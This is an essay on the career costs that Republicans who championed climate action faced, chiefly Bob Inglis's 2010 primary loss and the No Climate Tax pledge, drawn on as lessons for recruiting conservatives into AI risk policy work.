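# Career costs for Republicans who championed climate action, and what they suggest about AI risk policy

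## What a person can lose by breaking with the party

In June 2010 Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, a conservative Republican who had proposed a carbon dioxide tax, lost his party's nomination to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor. Gowdy won the runoff 71 to 29 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*.

AI risk policy is work on laws and government practices meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. People in congressional offices, federal agencies, think tanks and advocacy groups work on questions such as how companies should test powerful systems, guard them against theft and report dangerous failures.

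Anyone who recruits right-of-center Americans (Republicans, conservatives and libertarians) into this field has reason to study what happened to Inglis. A recruit would be arguing for government action against a harm that many in the party doubt or would rather leave to business, and Inglis is the standard example of a Republican who lost his seat for doing so. How much his example should worry a recruit depends on what caused his defeat and whether a young staffer could lose the same things as a congressman.

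### Primaries, runoffs and safe seats

American parties choose most of their candidates for Congress in primary elections, held some months before the November general election. In most states, the candidate with the most votes wins the primary, even with well under half. Some states require a majority, and if nobody gets one, the top two candidates compete in a runoff. USAFacts' *Runoff election definition* counts nine states that scheduled such runoffs for their 2026 congressional primaries. One is South Carolina, which holds its runoff two weeks after the first round.

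A sitting member who is forced into a runoff is usually in trouble, because most voters have already picked someone else. Inglis won 28 percent in the first round, and Roll Call's *Inglis Limps Into Runoff With Gowdy in South Carolina* (2010) said it was hard to see where he would get the other votes he needed. Turnout can also drop between rounds. Senator John Cornyn of Texas won more than 900,000 votes in March 2026 but just over 500,000 in the May runoff, which he lost (PBS, 2026).

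A safe seat is one where a party has so many more voters than its opponent that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. Before the 2026 primaries, the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates congressional races, rated 399 of the 435 House seats as safe, a figure that Unite America, a group campaigning for nonpartisan primaries, has publicized. A member in a safe seat can realistically lose it only to a challenger from their own party. Inglis held such a seat. About 77,000 people voted in his runoff, compared with nearly 217,000 in the district that November, when Gowdy won easily.

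Few people vote in these primaries. Turnout in 2022 was 21.3 percent of eligible voters, higher than in any of the previous four midterm cycles, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Nearly 80% of Eligible Voters Don’t Participate in Primaries*. Sherman (2024), in *87% Of U.S. House Elections Already Determined In Primaries*, calculated for Unite America that 18.1 million voters, or 7 percent of those eligible, had in effect filled 380 House seats before the general election. That figure warrants some caution, because the winner had no primary opponent in 169 of those seats, so primary voters decided nothing there, and because Unite America campaigns for election reform.

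Those voters also hold different views from the public. *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans* (Cerrone, 2026), a brief for the same group, found that conservatives made up 60 percent of voters in the decisive 2024 primaries but 33 percent of the voting-age population. Moderates made up 11 percent of those voters and 47 percent of the population. These figures cover both parties' primaries, so the Republican electorate alone must be more conservative than they suggest.

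Even so, primary voters seldom reject a sitting member. Brookings' *Congressional Elections* (2026) lists 397 House members who sought reelection in 2010, of whom four lost a primary. In 2024, four of 387 did. More lose in years when states have redrawn their districts (13 in 2012, 14 in 2022). The number is also high in 2026. By late August, Ballotpedia (2026) had counted 11 members beaten in primaries, four of them Republicans. Those four losses have little in common. Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost to a challenger whom President Trump had endorsed. Dan Crenshaw of Texas lost a primary in which Trump endorsed nobody. Andy Ogles of Tennessee lost despite having Trump's endorsement, and Cory Mills of Florida was under investigation by the House Ethics Committee.

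A loss rate of one percent in an ordinary year is weaker evidence than it looks that members can safely break with the party. Members who expect to lose often retire first, so they aren't counted as defeats. Others who fear a challenge vote in ways meant to prevent one. Lawmakers avoid compromise because they expect primary voters to punish it, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *2022 Primary Turnout*. Defeats would therefore be rare even if breaking with the party were so dangerous that hardly anyone tried it.

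Election rules make some difference. In 2021 seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump in his second impeachment trial, among them Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. NPR's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) compares their later careers. Alaska had moved to a single primary open to every voter, with four candidates advancing to November, and Murkowski won another term in 2022. Louisiana closed its Republican primary to registered Democrats, and in May 2026 Cassidy finished third with about a quarter of the vote. Reformers emphasize this contrast, but it involves only two senators, and several of the other five never ran again. Inglis lost even though his state does not register voters by party and lets any voter ask for a Republican ballot.

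### Five kinds of career cost

A career cost is a loss of office, money, employment, appointment or standing that a person suffers, or expects, for taking a policy position. Losing a nomination is the most visible kind, but most people who want to work on AI policy will never face it directly. The table shows who faces which costs.

| Career cost | Elected officials | Staff, scholars and advocates |
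|---|---|---|
| Losing a nomination | The chief electoral danger in a safe seat | Indirect: an aide's job ends when the member loses |
| Losing a general election | A danger mainly in competitive districts | Indirect, in the same way |
| Losing donors | Contributors stop giving, or pay for an opponent | Funders drop the think tank or group that pays the salary |
| Being passed over for jobs and appointments | Committee posts, party leadership, a place in an administration | The chief danger: congressional offices, agencies, the White House, think tanks |
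| Losing friends and standing | Colleagues, local activists, church and neighbors | Professional circles where people hear of jobs and vouch for each other |

The general election matters little to a Republican in a safe seat. Even in 2010, when 54 House members lost in November, Brookings records only two seats that passed from a defeated Republican to a Democrat. In a competitive district, however, swing voters may reward a member for independence. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania holds one of the few such seats, but he told NPR that fear of a more extreme primary opponent discourages his colleagues from compromising.

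Donors who withhold money from a politician may also spend it against them. Much of this money now moves through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Brookings noted that Massie lost in the most expensive House primary in the country's history. Super PACs do not always punish moderation; Ballotpedia reports that one backed by renewable energy interests spent $2 million against Ogles.

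Being passed over for a job is harder to study than losing an election, where the votes are counted publicly. A hiring manager who sets aside a résumé because the applicant once worked for the wrong organization leaves no record. The applicant may never learn the reason, or may suspect that reason when it was something else. The best statistics on career losses therefore describe members of Congress, while the people AI policy groups mostly hope to recruit face losses that nobody counts. These people are also less protected than a defeated congressman, who leaves with a name and a network. A 25-year-old aide who gets a reputation for being politically unreliable may have forty years of a party career to lose.

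In politics, losing friends also hurts a person's career. An aide's next job often comes through a former colleague's recommendation. Someone whose former colleagues no longer quite trust them loses those recommendations as well as the friendships.

### How one defeat can deter many people

A politician who considers sponsoring an unpopular bill does not know whether voters will punish them for it. The expected loss is the perceived chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If that exceeds what the politician hopes to gain, they will not sponsor the bill.

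In an example with invented numbers, a hundred legislators privately favor a bill. Each values the seat at 100 points and the good of sponsoring the bill at 4 points. Each also believes that sponsorship adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the next primary. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2 points, which is less than 4, so all hundred sponsor the bill. At the next election, one of them is defeated by a wide margin, and national newspapers blame the bill. The other ninety-nine now guess that the added risk is 10 percentage points. Their expected loss rises to 10 points, so they all drop the bill.

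Suppose the added risk was in fact 2 points. A hundred sponsors should then have expected about two extra defeats among them, and they suffered one, which is mildly reassuring. But ninety-nine legislators who have dropped a bill will not learn this, because no sponsors are left whose survival could correct their guess. Both mistaken and well-founded fears can last a long time this way, and an outside observer cannot tell which is which.

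Anyone who wants to weaken the deterrent can lower either the perceived chance of losing a job or the penalty for losing it. Honest examples of people who took the position and kept their jobs should lower the perceived chance. Having another job lined up reduces the penalty.

Some groups deliberately push the same factors in the other direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, set out to make an example of Representative Al Green, a Texas Democrat, in 2026. Green lost his runoff by more than two to one. But Republicans had redrawn his district, he had to run against another sitting member on that member's home territory, and Democratic voters were inclined to replace older politicians. Any of these might have been enough to defeat him without Fairshake's help. Legislators in other states, however, see that Fairshake promised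 to punish Green and that he then lost.

Trump has used primaries against Republicans in much the same spirit. PBS counts among his victims five Indiana state senators who had voted to block his plan for the state's congressional map. They had defied their party's leader on something he had asked for, which is a different offense from holding an unusual view about energy or technology. Republicans who fear being punished for defiance need not fear holding such a view, but they may if it now takes less to draw a primary challenge. Nick Troiano, who runs Unite America, told NPR that voting with the party only 90 percent of the time is now reason enough to draw an opponent, though this was his judgment and he gave no figures.

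### Carbon taxes and cap and trade

Inglis proposed a carbon tax, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases when burned. The government can collect it from the companies that mine, drill or import the fuel, which pass most of it on in their prices. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases just under nine kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $20 a metric ton would add about 18 cents to the price. Higher prices lead people and firms to look for ways to burn less fuel.

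Under cap and trade, the government sets a legal limit on total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. A company must hold a permit for every ton it emits, and companies may buy and sell permits. If one power company can cut a ton for $10 and another only for $40, both gain when the first makes the cut and sells its spare permit to the second for $25. A cap fixes the amount of pollution in advance and lets the price vary, while a tax does the reverse. Both make energy from coal, oil and gas more expensive.

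A carbon tax is revenue-neutral when the government gives back everything it raises, either by cutting other taxes, such as income or payroll taxes, or by paying the public. This matters a lot to conservatives, who tend to suspect that any new tax will pay for a larger government. Some households will still be worse off, such as a family that drives long distances and pays little of whatever tax Congress has cut.

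### Republicans and climate before 2009

Republicans had helped advance these ideas. President George H. W. Bush signed the 1990 law that set up cap and trade for sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and two years later he signed the United Nations treaty on climate change. But the party's support for limits on carbon dioxide was never broad. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. George W. Bush promised in his 2000 campaign to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants but dropped the promise within weeks of taking office. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who led the environment committee from 2003, called the threat of catastrophic warming a hoax.

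Senator John McCain of Arizona was the party's most prominent supporter of limits on emissions. He and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote a cap-and-trade bill that failed in the Senate by 43 votes to 55 in 2003. Only a handful of Republicans voted for it, but McCain reintroduced it in later years. In 2008 he won the Republican nomination for president, and that May he campaigned on a cap-and-trade plan to cut emissions to 60 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. Republican primary voters did not treat his position as disqualifying. It is harder to say whether they had forgiven it or barely noticed it, because the contest had turned mostly on other matters and McCain built his lead against a divided field.

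Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, made a television advertisement that same spring with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. They sat together on a sofa and agreed that the country had to act on climate change. A group founded by Al Gore paid for the advertisement. Gingrich had left Congress nine years earlier and wasn't facing a primary at the time. In June most Republican senators helped block another cap-and-trade bill, although John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, had written it with Lieberman. Gasoline had just reached $4 a gallon, and the bill's opponents talked mainly about energy prices.

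## Bob Inglis's carbon tax bill and his defeat in 2010

Bob Inglis came to support climate action in these same years. He entered the House in 1993 as a combative conservative. He kept a promise to serve only three terms, lost a Senate race in 1998, practiced real estate law in Greenville and won his old seat back in 2004. During his first six years in Congress, he called climate change nonsense. He recalled in Carnegie Council's *Free-Enterprise Solutions to Climate Change, with Bob Inglis* (2017) that all he knew about it then was that Al Gore was for it.

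### How Inglis changed his mind

When Inglis ran again in 2004, his oldest child, a son who had just turned 18, said he would vote for him but told him he had to clean up his act on the environment. Inglis's wife and four daughters agreed.

Inglis then went to Antarctica with the House Science Committee and saw evidence from ice cores that carbon dioxide had climbed since the Industrial Revolution. Ice traps air as it forms, so a deep core holds air from past centuries, and scientists can compare the carbon dioxide in each layer with the temperature at the time. On another committee trip, he snorkeled over the Great Barrier Reef with Scott Heron, an Australian climate scientist whose religious feeling about the corals impressed him. Inglis said he came home wanting to be like Heron, and he introduced his bill.

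*Generational test for Republicans* (VandeHei and Harris, 2007) reported Inglis's change of mind on climate in November 2007, a year and a half before the bill, and mentioned a trip to Greenland that he left out of his 2017 account. He was also confident about the politics, and predicted that Republicans would "get hammered" if they ignored the issue. An environmental group had just paid a Republican pollster to survey the 49 most competitive House districts. Independents there wanted cuts in emissions, and Republicans were more sympathetic than the pollster had expected, though they were unlikely to punish a member who did nothing. Inglis held a safe seat, so independents could do little to help him in the general election.

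### The Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act

In December 2008 Inglis and Arthur Laffer, an economist who had advised President Reagan, proposed in The New York Times that Congress tax carbon dioxide and cut other taxes by the same amount. Inglis introduced the idea as a bill on May 13, 2009. LegiScan's *Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act of 2009* (2009) lists two cosponsors, Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, and Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat. Inglis's bill was one of three carbon tax bills in the House that spring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market-Based Greenhouse Gas Control* (2009), and Democrats wrote the other two.

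The tax would have started at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2010 and risen every year, with an adjustment for inflation, to $100 in 2040. Companies would have paid it where fuel entered the economy, at the mine, the refinery or the gas pipeline. *The Triple Win*, a two-page summary by Inglis, Lipinski and Flake, estimated that the tax would raise as much as $88.7 billion in the first year. All of that would have gone to cutting the payroll tax, which then took 6.2 percent of wages up to $106,800 from the employee and the same from the employer. The sponsors expected a cut of more than a tenth. For someone earning $40,000, a tenth off the employee's share comes to $248 a year. Retirees have no wages to tax, so the bill would also have raised their Social Security benefits to help with energy costs.

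At the starting rate, the tax on the carbon dioxide from burning a gallon of gasoline would have been about 13 cents. The sponsors put it at 15 cents, just under 6 percent of the $2.57 that a gallon cost in 2006, but they may have counted emissions from refining as well. By 2040 the tax would have reached 89 cents a gallon, before inflation. Coal releases far more carbon dioxide than gasoline for every dollar it costs, and the sponsors calculated that the starting rate would raise its price by 83.5 percent.

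A driver who bought 600 gallons in the first year would have paid about $80 more at the pump. But the whole tax would have cost almost $290 for each person in the country, most of it through electricity bills and the price of goods. A family with one earner, several children and coal-fired electricity would probably have paid more than it saved.

The bill also addressed two conservative objections. The first was that a carbon tax would drive factories to China and India. Inglis would have charged importers the same tax and refunded it to exporters, so that a foreign steelmaker selling in the United States had no advantage over an American one. The second was that Congress would eventually keep the money, so the bill required a two-thirds vote to raise the tax beyond what the payroll cut cost. However, a later Congress could have repealed that rule by an ordinary majority.

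House Republican leaders took no interest in Inglis's carbon tax bill. Inglis blamed "the t-word" in an interview with David Corn for the Mother Jones article *Confessions of a Tea Party Casualty*. Neither of the two committees that received the bill acted on it, so he never cast a vote for a carbon tax.

Inglis voted against the Democrats' alternative, the Waxman-Markey bill. According to Voteview's summary, it would have set up cap and trade with the goal of cutting emissions from the sources it covered to 83 percent below their 2005 level by 2050. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never passed it. Inglis told Corn that the bill's trading scheme was hopelessly complicated and that the bill would help Chinese and Indian manufacturers. He told The Washington Times (2015) that he had written his own bill because "if you're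 going to oppose, you need to propose."

### From 67 percent to 29

| Republican contest | Inglis | Leading opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, June 2008 | 37,571 votes (67.0%) | Charles Jeter, 18,545 (33.0%) |
| First round, June 8, 2010 | 23,877 (27.5%) | Trey Gowdy, 34,103 (39.2%) |
| Runoff, June 22, 2010 | about 22,600 (29.3%) | Trey Gowdy, about 54,400 (70.7%) |

Inglis received over a third fewer votes in the first round of the 2010 primary than he had in 2008, even though more people voted. Turnout rose from about 56,000 to 87,000, partly because the state was also choosing a Republican nominee for governor. In the runoff, Inglis's vote fell again while Gowdy's rose by about 20,000. Nearly all the returning voters who had backed the three eliminated candidates must have chosen Gowdy.

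Many of the 2010 voters had not voted in 2008, so part of Inglis's collapse may have come from new voters rather than from old supporters who turned on him. The vote totals cannot show how much of it did.

### What happened between the two primaries

In February 2007, Inglis was one of 17 House Republicans who voted for a Democratic resolution against the "surge," President Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq. That vote was a key reason he drew a primary challenger in 2008, according to Roll Call's *S.C. Lawmaker Faces Crowded GOP Primary* (2010). But he won that primary by two to one, so the surge vote alone was not enough to turn his voters against him that spring.

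Inglis's belief in climate change was already public before he faced Jeter in the 2008 primary. *Inglis unveils 'action plan'* (Hoover, 2008) describes a booklet of plans for the country that he released three weeks before the vote, with climate change among its seven subjects. *Inglis, Jeter rebuff gas tax holiday* (Spencer, 2008) reports that the two candidates argued about energy a week later. Inglis disliked conventional coal plants because of their carbon dioxide and opposed drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Jeter favored the drilling, saw no short-term alternative to coal, doubted "catastrophic" climate change and said that Gore had undermined the country. Inglis told supporters at a campaign lunch that Republicans had put themselves in a weird spot because they were afraid to do right by the environment in case it looked green.

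Voters who disliked Inglis's view of climate could have voted for Jeter in 2008, but two-thirds of voters chose Inglis. However, Jeter raised less than $30,000, and many voters may have heard little of his case.

Inglis did several other things after that primary that Republicans held against him. In October 2008 he voted for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue President Bush had asked for. The carbon tax followed in the winter and spring. In August 2009 a woman at a public meeting told him that the broadcaster Glenn Beck frightened her, and he suggested that she turn Beck off. The crowd shouted in protest, and someone set up a website with the motto "We choose to keep Glenn Beck and replace Bob!" In September he and six other Republicans voted to rebuke Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolinian who had shouted "You lie!" at President Obama during a speech to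 Congress.

Roll Call's *Inglis Faces Deluge of Primary Challengers in South Carolina 4* (2009) counted five challengers, including Gowdy, on June 9, 2009, before the Beck remark and the Wilson vote. The remark and the vote may have cost Inglis votes, but they cannot explain why these five ran against him. TARP was eight months old by then, while the carbon tax bill was less than four weeks old, which left little time to plan a campaign for Congress, though Inglis had made the proposal in a national newspaper the previous December.

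The challengers' own explanations point more to TARP than to the carbon tax. State Senator David Thomas, the fifth to enter, said he was disappointed in Inglis for his votes on the surge and the bailout. *‘Conservative’ Issue For South Carolina’s Inglis* (Wallbank, 2009), a long account of the race published that August, quoted Thomas. It mentioned the Beck affair and Inglis's votes for stricter vehicle emissions standards but not the carbon tax. A local Republican strategist still thought Inglis was the favorite and doubted that voters were angry enough to remove him.

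Based on the timing, the bailout and the carbon tax are the two main possible causes of Inglis's defeat, but the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Other changes between the two primaries could also have contributed. The economy had collapsed, a Democrat had become president, and the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and Obama's policies, had formed. Positions that Republican voters tolerated in June 2008 may have looked disloyal two years later. Inglis thinks so. He said in 2017 that a Republican could safely accept climate science in early 2008 but not by the end of that year.

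Inglis also faced a much better opponent. Gowdy had been the chief prosecutor in Spartanburg, at one end of the district, for a decade. He expected to have raised nearly $400,000 by the end of March 2010, and he almost matched Inglis's fundraising over the whole primary. Inglis was a reluctant fundraiser. He had spent less than any other House incumbent in South Carolina in 2008, and some of his old donors now refused to give. He was also slow to attack. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* noted that in his last advertisement Inglis ignored Gowdy and admitted to having "made mistakes." A stronger campaign might have narrowed the gap, but advertising alone is unlikely to explain a 41-point margin.

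### What Inglis and others blamed

Inglis has explained his defeat in different ways. In August 2010, a few weeks after the runoff, he mostly blamed his refusal to say what angry voters wanted to hear about Obama. Donors who had funded his earlier campaigns told him that the president was a "socialist, communist Marxist" who planned to become a dictator, and they gave him nothing when he did not agree. Voters listened for the word "socialist" in his answers and looked disappointed when he avoided it. The Christian Science Monitor reported the same explanation that month. Climate came up only in passing. When Corn asked why conservatives had turned against the issue, Inglis said that if he knew, he might not have lost.

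By November he ranked climate first among his offenses, though he still listed the surge and TARP. He told Lehman (2010), in *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*, that his "most enduring heresy" was saying that climate change was real. "That was the one that was most damaging, I'm convinced," he said. He used the phrase about heresy again in 2015 and 2017. In April 2026 he gave a more even account to an audience in Spokane, Washington, naming the carbon tax as part of the explanation along with his votes on the surge and the bailout, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Former South Carolina Rep. brings ‘conservative solution to climate change’ to Spokane*.

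Each of these accounts has an obvious source of bias. Corn was writing about the Tea Party and Lehman was writing for ClimateWire, which covers climate policy, so each got an answer on his own subject. From 2012 Inglis also ran a group that promoted conservative climate policy, and he was a more interesting speaker on climate if he had lost his seat over it rather than over a bank rescue. That motive can't explain the November interview, though, because he gave it while still in Congress and had no settled plans.

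He may also have meant something other than votes when he called the heresy enduring. Republicans could forget a vote on TARP once the banks had repaid the money, but Inglis kept talking about climate. He told The Washington Times that after he took up the issue, other Republicans' attitude was "Don't get in the frame if somebody's got a camera." He described this as losing his tribe. That loss of standing was itself damage to his career. He is the best witness to it, but he knew why 54,000 people voted for Gowdy only from what they chose to tell him.

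Reporters who covered the race in 2010 usually put TARP first. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go*, published the day before the runoff, called TARP Inglis's "biggest sin," then listed the surge, climate legislation and the Wilson vote. Fox News named the bailout and the Beck remark but did not mention climate. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis*, from a conservative magazine pleased to see him go, mentioned only TARP. Roll Call's runoff report gave more space to Gowdy's portrait of Inglis as a Washington insider and added that his environmental work had "occasionally angered conservatives."

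Gowdy used climate against Inglis, but most people who described the race at the time did not think it was the main charge. In March 2010 Gowdy accused Inglis of sending mixed signals on several matters, from the individual mandate in the health care bill to global warming. Corn, who had good reason to play up climate, summarized Gowdy's attacks as being about the bailout and the surge.

Reporters who attributed Inglis's defeat to TARP may have been repeating each other. TARP was a popular explanation for Republican defeats that spring, partly because it was a national story. The Vindicator's *Bailout vote could claim GOP lawmakers* made the connection before the runoff votes were counted. A reporter looking for local opposition to Inglis's carbon tax bill, which had died in committee, would have needed to talk to many voters in Greenville and Spartanburg.

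### TARP in other Republican primaries

There was good reason to think that supporting TARP was politically dangerous. *Tough Votes, Mixed Support* (Heimlich 2010), published on the day of the primary's first round, reported a national Pew Research Center poll in which 49 percent of the public said they were less likely to vote for a candidate who had supported TARP and 14 percent said more likely. Among Republicans, 63 percent took a negative view. However, people can easily tell a pollster they are "less likely" to vote for someone without acting on it, and the question was about a candidate in general, not a congressman people had known since 1992.

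Gresham Barrett is the closest comparison to Inglis. He represented the neighboring district, had also voted for TARP, and ran for governor in 2010 with no carbon tax to defend. He bought television time to explain his TARP vote, but "they can't get over it," he said in a report carried by KPBS (2010). He lost his runoff to Nikki Haley by 65 to 35 percent, on the same day as Inglis and among many of the same voters. Inglis's 29 percent is not far below Barrett's 35, which suggests that a South Carolina Republican could lose heavily in June 2010 without having said anything about climate. But Haley had only just missed a majority in the first round, so Barrett would have struggled in the runoff even without his TARP vote.

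Other Republicans who had voted for the 2008 bank bailout also lost races in 2010. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah finished third at his party's state convention in May. He complained in KSL's *Republicans suffering for 2008 bank bailout vote* that Utah's banks and businesses had unanimously begged him to vote yes. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison had already lost the primary for governor of Texas. In September, *the curse of tarp* (2010), a post on the Massachusetts political blog Blue Mass Group, also listed Senator Lisa Murkowski, who had lost her primary in Alaska, and Representative Mike Castle, who had lost the Senate primary in Delaware.

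Such lists are weak evidence because they were compiled by looking for candidates who lost. Ninety-one House Republicans voted for TARP, and Mataconis (2010), in *Republicans Who Voted For TARP Having A Bad 2010 So Far*, conceded that one of them, John Boozman, had won his Senate primary in Arkansas by a landslide. Roy Blunt, who had negotiated the rescue for House Republicans, won his Senate primary in Missouri. Mike Conaway of Texas voted against TARP before voting for it. He drew primary challengers over TARP and survived, according to Roll Call's *Debt Ceiling Vote Is TARP Part 2* (2011).

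A fair test would compare all the Republicans who voted for TARP with all those who voted against it. In the nearest published analysis, The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010), two political scientists examined four controversial votes, including TARP and cap and trade, first as a combined index and then separately. They looked only at Democratic incumbents who faced an opponent in November, so their results do not carry over to Republican primary voters.

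House races allow a crude version of the test. Two of the four House members who lost primaries in 2010 were Republicans, Inglis and Parker Griffith of Alabama. Griffith had entered Congress as a Democrat in 2009, too late to vote on TARP. Inglis was therefore the only one of the dozens of Republican TARP supporters seeking reelection to the House who lost a primary, and none of the dozens of Republican opponents seeking reelection did. Supporting TARP very seldom cost Republicans their House seats, whatever its effect on their share of the vote. Republicans who ran for statewide office did worse, perhaps because they faced better-known rivals and voters who had never chosen them before.

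### Republicans who backed a price on carbon

Jeff Flake's case is the reverse of Barrett's. He cosponsored the carbon tax bill, but he had voted against TARP and was known for opposing government spending. He won his House primary in August 2010. Two years later he ran for the Senate in a primary that cost more than $11 million and beat Wil Cardon by a wide margin (Duda 2012, *Flake trounces Cardon*). Cosponsoring the bill was safer than writing it, since people who disliked it could blame Inglis. Even so, a rich opponent with months of advertising could have used the bill against Flake, and Flake still won. He introduced another carbon tax in December 2018, shortly before leaving the Senate, according to Townhall (2018).

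The eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey took a larger risk than either sponsor, because their votes helped pass a Democratic bill that most of their party regarded as an energy tax.

| Republican | Next contest after the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Bono Mack, California | House, 2010 | Won the primary and the election |
| Mike Castle, Delaware | Senate, 2010 | Lost the primary to Christine O'Donnell |
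| Mark Kirk, Illinois | Senate, 2010 | Won the primary and the election |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | House, 2010 | Won the primary and the election |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | House, 2010 | Won the primary and the election |
| John McHugh, New York | None | Left in 2009 to become Obama's secretary of the Army |
| Dave Reichert, Washington | House, 2010 | Won the election after an all-party primary |
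| Chris Smith, New Jersey | House, 2010 | Won the primary and the election |

All five who ran for the House again won. Castle lost to a candidate whom party leaders considered unelectable, but he had also voted for TARP, and critics used both votes against him. Kirk had cast the same two votes and won, but by then he had promised to oppose cap and trade in the Senate. His victory shows that a Republican could survive the vote after disowning it, but not what would have happened if he had defended it.

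These members also had different voters from Inglis. Most represented suburban or coastal districts that Obama had carried in 2008, where seeming independent could help a Republican in the general election and local party members were used to moderates. Upstate South Carolina had few moderates. The eight cases show that voting for a carbon price did not end careers everywhere, but they are weak evidence about the risk to a Republican from a district like Inglis's.

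Counting Inglis and Flake, seven Republicans who had supported a carbon price in that Congress ran for their House seats again, and only Inglis lost a primary. One in seven is well above the usual loss rate of about one in a hundred, but the difference rests entirely on Inglis, and the cause of his defeat is what is in dispute. None of the other six lost a primary, though six cases are too few to prove anything.

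### Whether climate cost him the seat

Inglis fell about 16,000 votes short of the roughly 38,500 he needed to win the runoff. Climate therefore cost him his seat only if at least 16,000 of Gowdy's 54,400 voters, nearly three in ten, would otherwise have chosen him. The same test applies to TARP or any other single cause, and the larger the loss, the harder it is to believe that removing one grievance would have changed the result.

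Several grievances together can defeat a candidate even when removing any one of them would not have saved him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 of Gowdy's voters would have rejected Inglis over TARP and 20,000 over climate, with 15,000 people in both groups. If Inglis had never mentioned climate, only the 5,000 who objected to climate alone would have come back to him, and he would still have lost. He would also have lost if he had voted against TARP but kept the carbon tax. Without either, 25,000 voters would have returned and he would have won. In that case, it would make no sense to ask which of the two issues had beaten him.

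Voters' objections to Inglis probably overlapped, because voters tend to treat separate offenses as signs of the same fault. In Bend Bulletin's *Challengers using TARP votes to tar incumbents* (2010), Nathan Gonzales, a nonpartisan election analyst, said TARP was "part of a bigger narrative" that candidates were building against incumbents. In South Carolina, the narrative was that Inglis was no longer a firm conservative. Yet in the first seven months of 2009 he had sided with his party on 96 percent of the votes that divided Republicans from Democrats, and the American Conservative Union gave him a lifetime score of 93 percent. His carbon tax, his kind word for Al Gore and his warning about Glenn Beck made a stronger impression than his voting record.

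His position on climate probably lost Inglis votes. His opponent raised it, several reporters listed it as a factor, and voters told him about it. It may also have helped bring in challengers or keep donors away, which wouldn't show up in what voters said about the runoff. On the evidence from 2010, however, his vote for TARP hurt him more, and he would most likely have lost, or come very close to losing, without the carbon tax. A survey of runoff voters could overturn this judgment, but a national poll about the bailout could not.

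Inglis's defeat shows that a strong conservative record does little to protect a Republican who is already in trouble for other reasons, and that a tax swap designed to appeal to conservatives can fail to win them over. A cautious colleague would most want to know how much risk taking up climate adds for a Republican who has not offended the party in any other way, and this defeat can't be used to estimate that. Flake is closer to that case, and he kept winning elections.

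Republicans in Congress had a practical reason to draw a lesson about climate from Inglis's defeat rather than one about TARP. By the summer of 2010 they could not take back their votes on TARP, and the program was due to end within months, but votes on climate were still to come. A member worried by his 71 to 29 loss could easily stop talking about carbon dioxide.

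## How other Republicans were pressed to drop climate policy, 2009 to 2016

Inglis's defeat was one of several warnings to Republicans in those years against supporting climate policy. Conservative groups asked candidates to sign pledges on the issue, and county parties condemned a senator who worked on a climate bill. The president of one advocacy group said publicly that it would spend money against Republicans who supported such policies.

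### Two pledges

Americans for Prosperity is a conservative advocacy group backed by Charles and David Koch, brothers whose company runs oil refineries and pipelines. In 2008 it began asking politicians to sign a "No Climate Tax" pledge. Signers promised to vote against any climate bill that would increase government revenue overall. That July, Representative Jim Jordan of Ohio became the first member of Congress to sign, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (2017). By Election Day 2010, 165 members of Congress and candidates had signed, including 83 of the 92 newly elected members.

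Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action* counted at least 153 representatives and 20 senators in the incoming Congress who had signed the pledge. They included the whole House Republican leadership and no Democrats. The group behind the pledge also sought signatures from state and local officials. A 2013 investigation at American University, which Grist summarized, found 411 signers in office, among them the Idaho state treasurer and three Arkansas justices of the peace. Candidates for Congress often start in such posts, so some would have made the promise years before they could vote on a federal climate bill.

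These numbers do not show that the pledge won anyone an election, since Republicans did well almost everywhere in 2010. Most signers probably opposed climate taxes already, so they gave up nothing by signing. The pledge mattered more to members who might later want to change position, because an opponent could then accuse them of breaking a written promise.

The pledge's literal wording allowed Inglis's bill, which would have returned all the money it raised. A writer at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, pointed this out in 2015, when he counted about 140 House members and 26 senators as signers. James Valvo of Americans for Prosperity had said much the same to Inside Climate News in 2010. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank in North Carolina, thought the wording was too weak because a signer could still vote for cap and trade if the government gave the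 permits away.

But Americans for Prosperity went further than the wording of the pledge it sponsored. According to a report published by Senator Whitehouse's office, a Democratic source, the group warned that Republicans who supported a carbon tax or climate regulation would "be at a severe disadvantage in the Republican nomination process." Members who relied on the pledge's exception for revenue-neutral taxes would have had to explain it to primary voters while the group campaigned against them.

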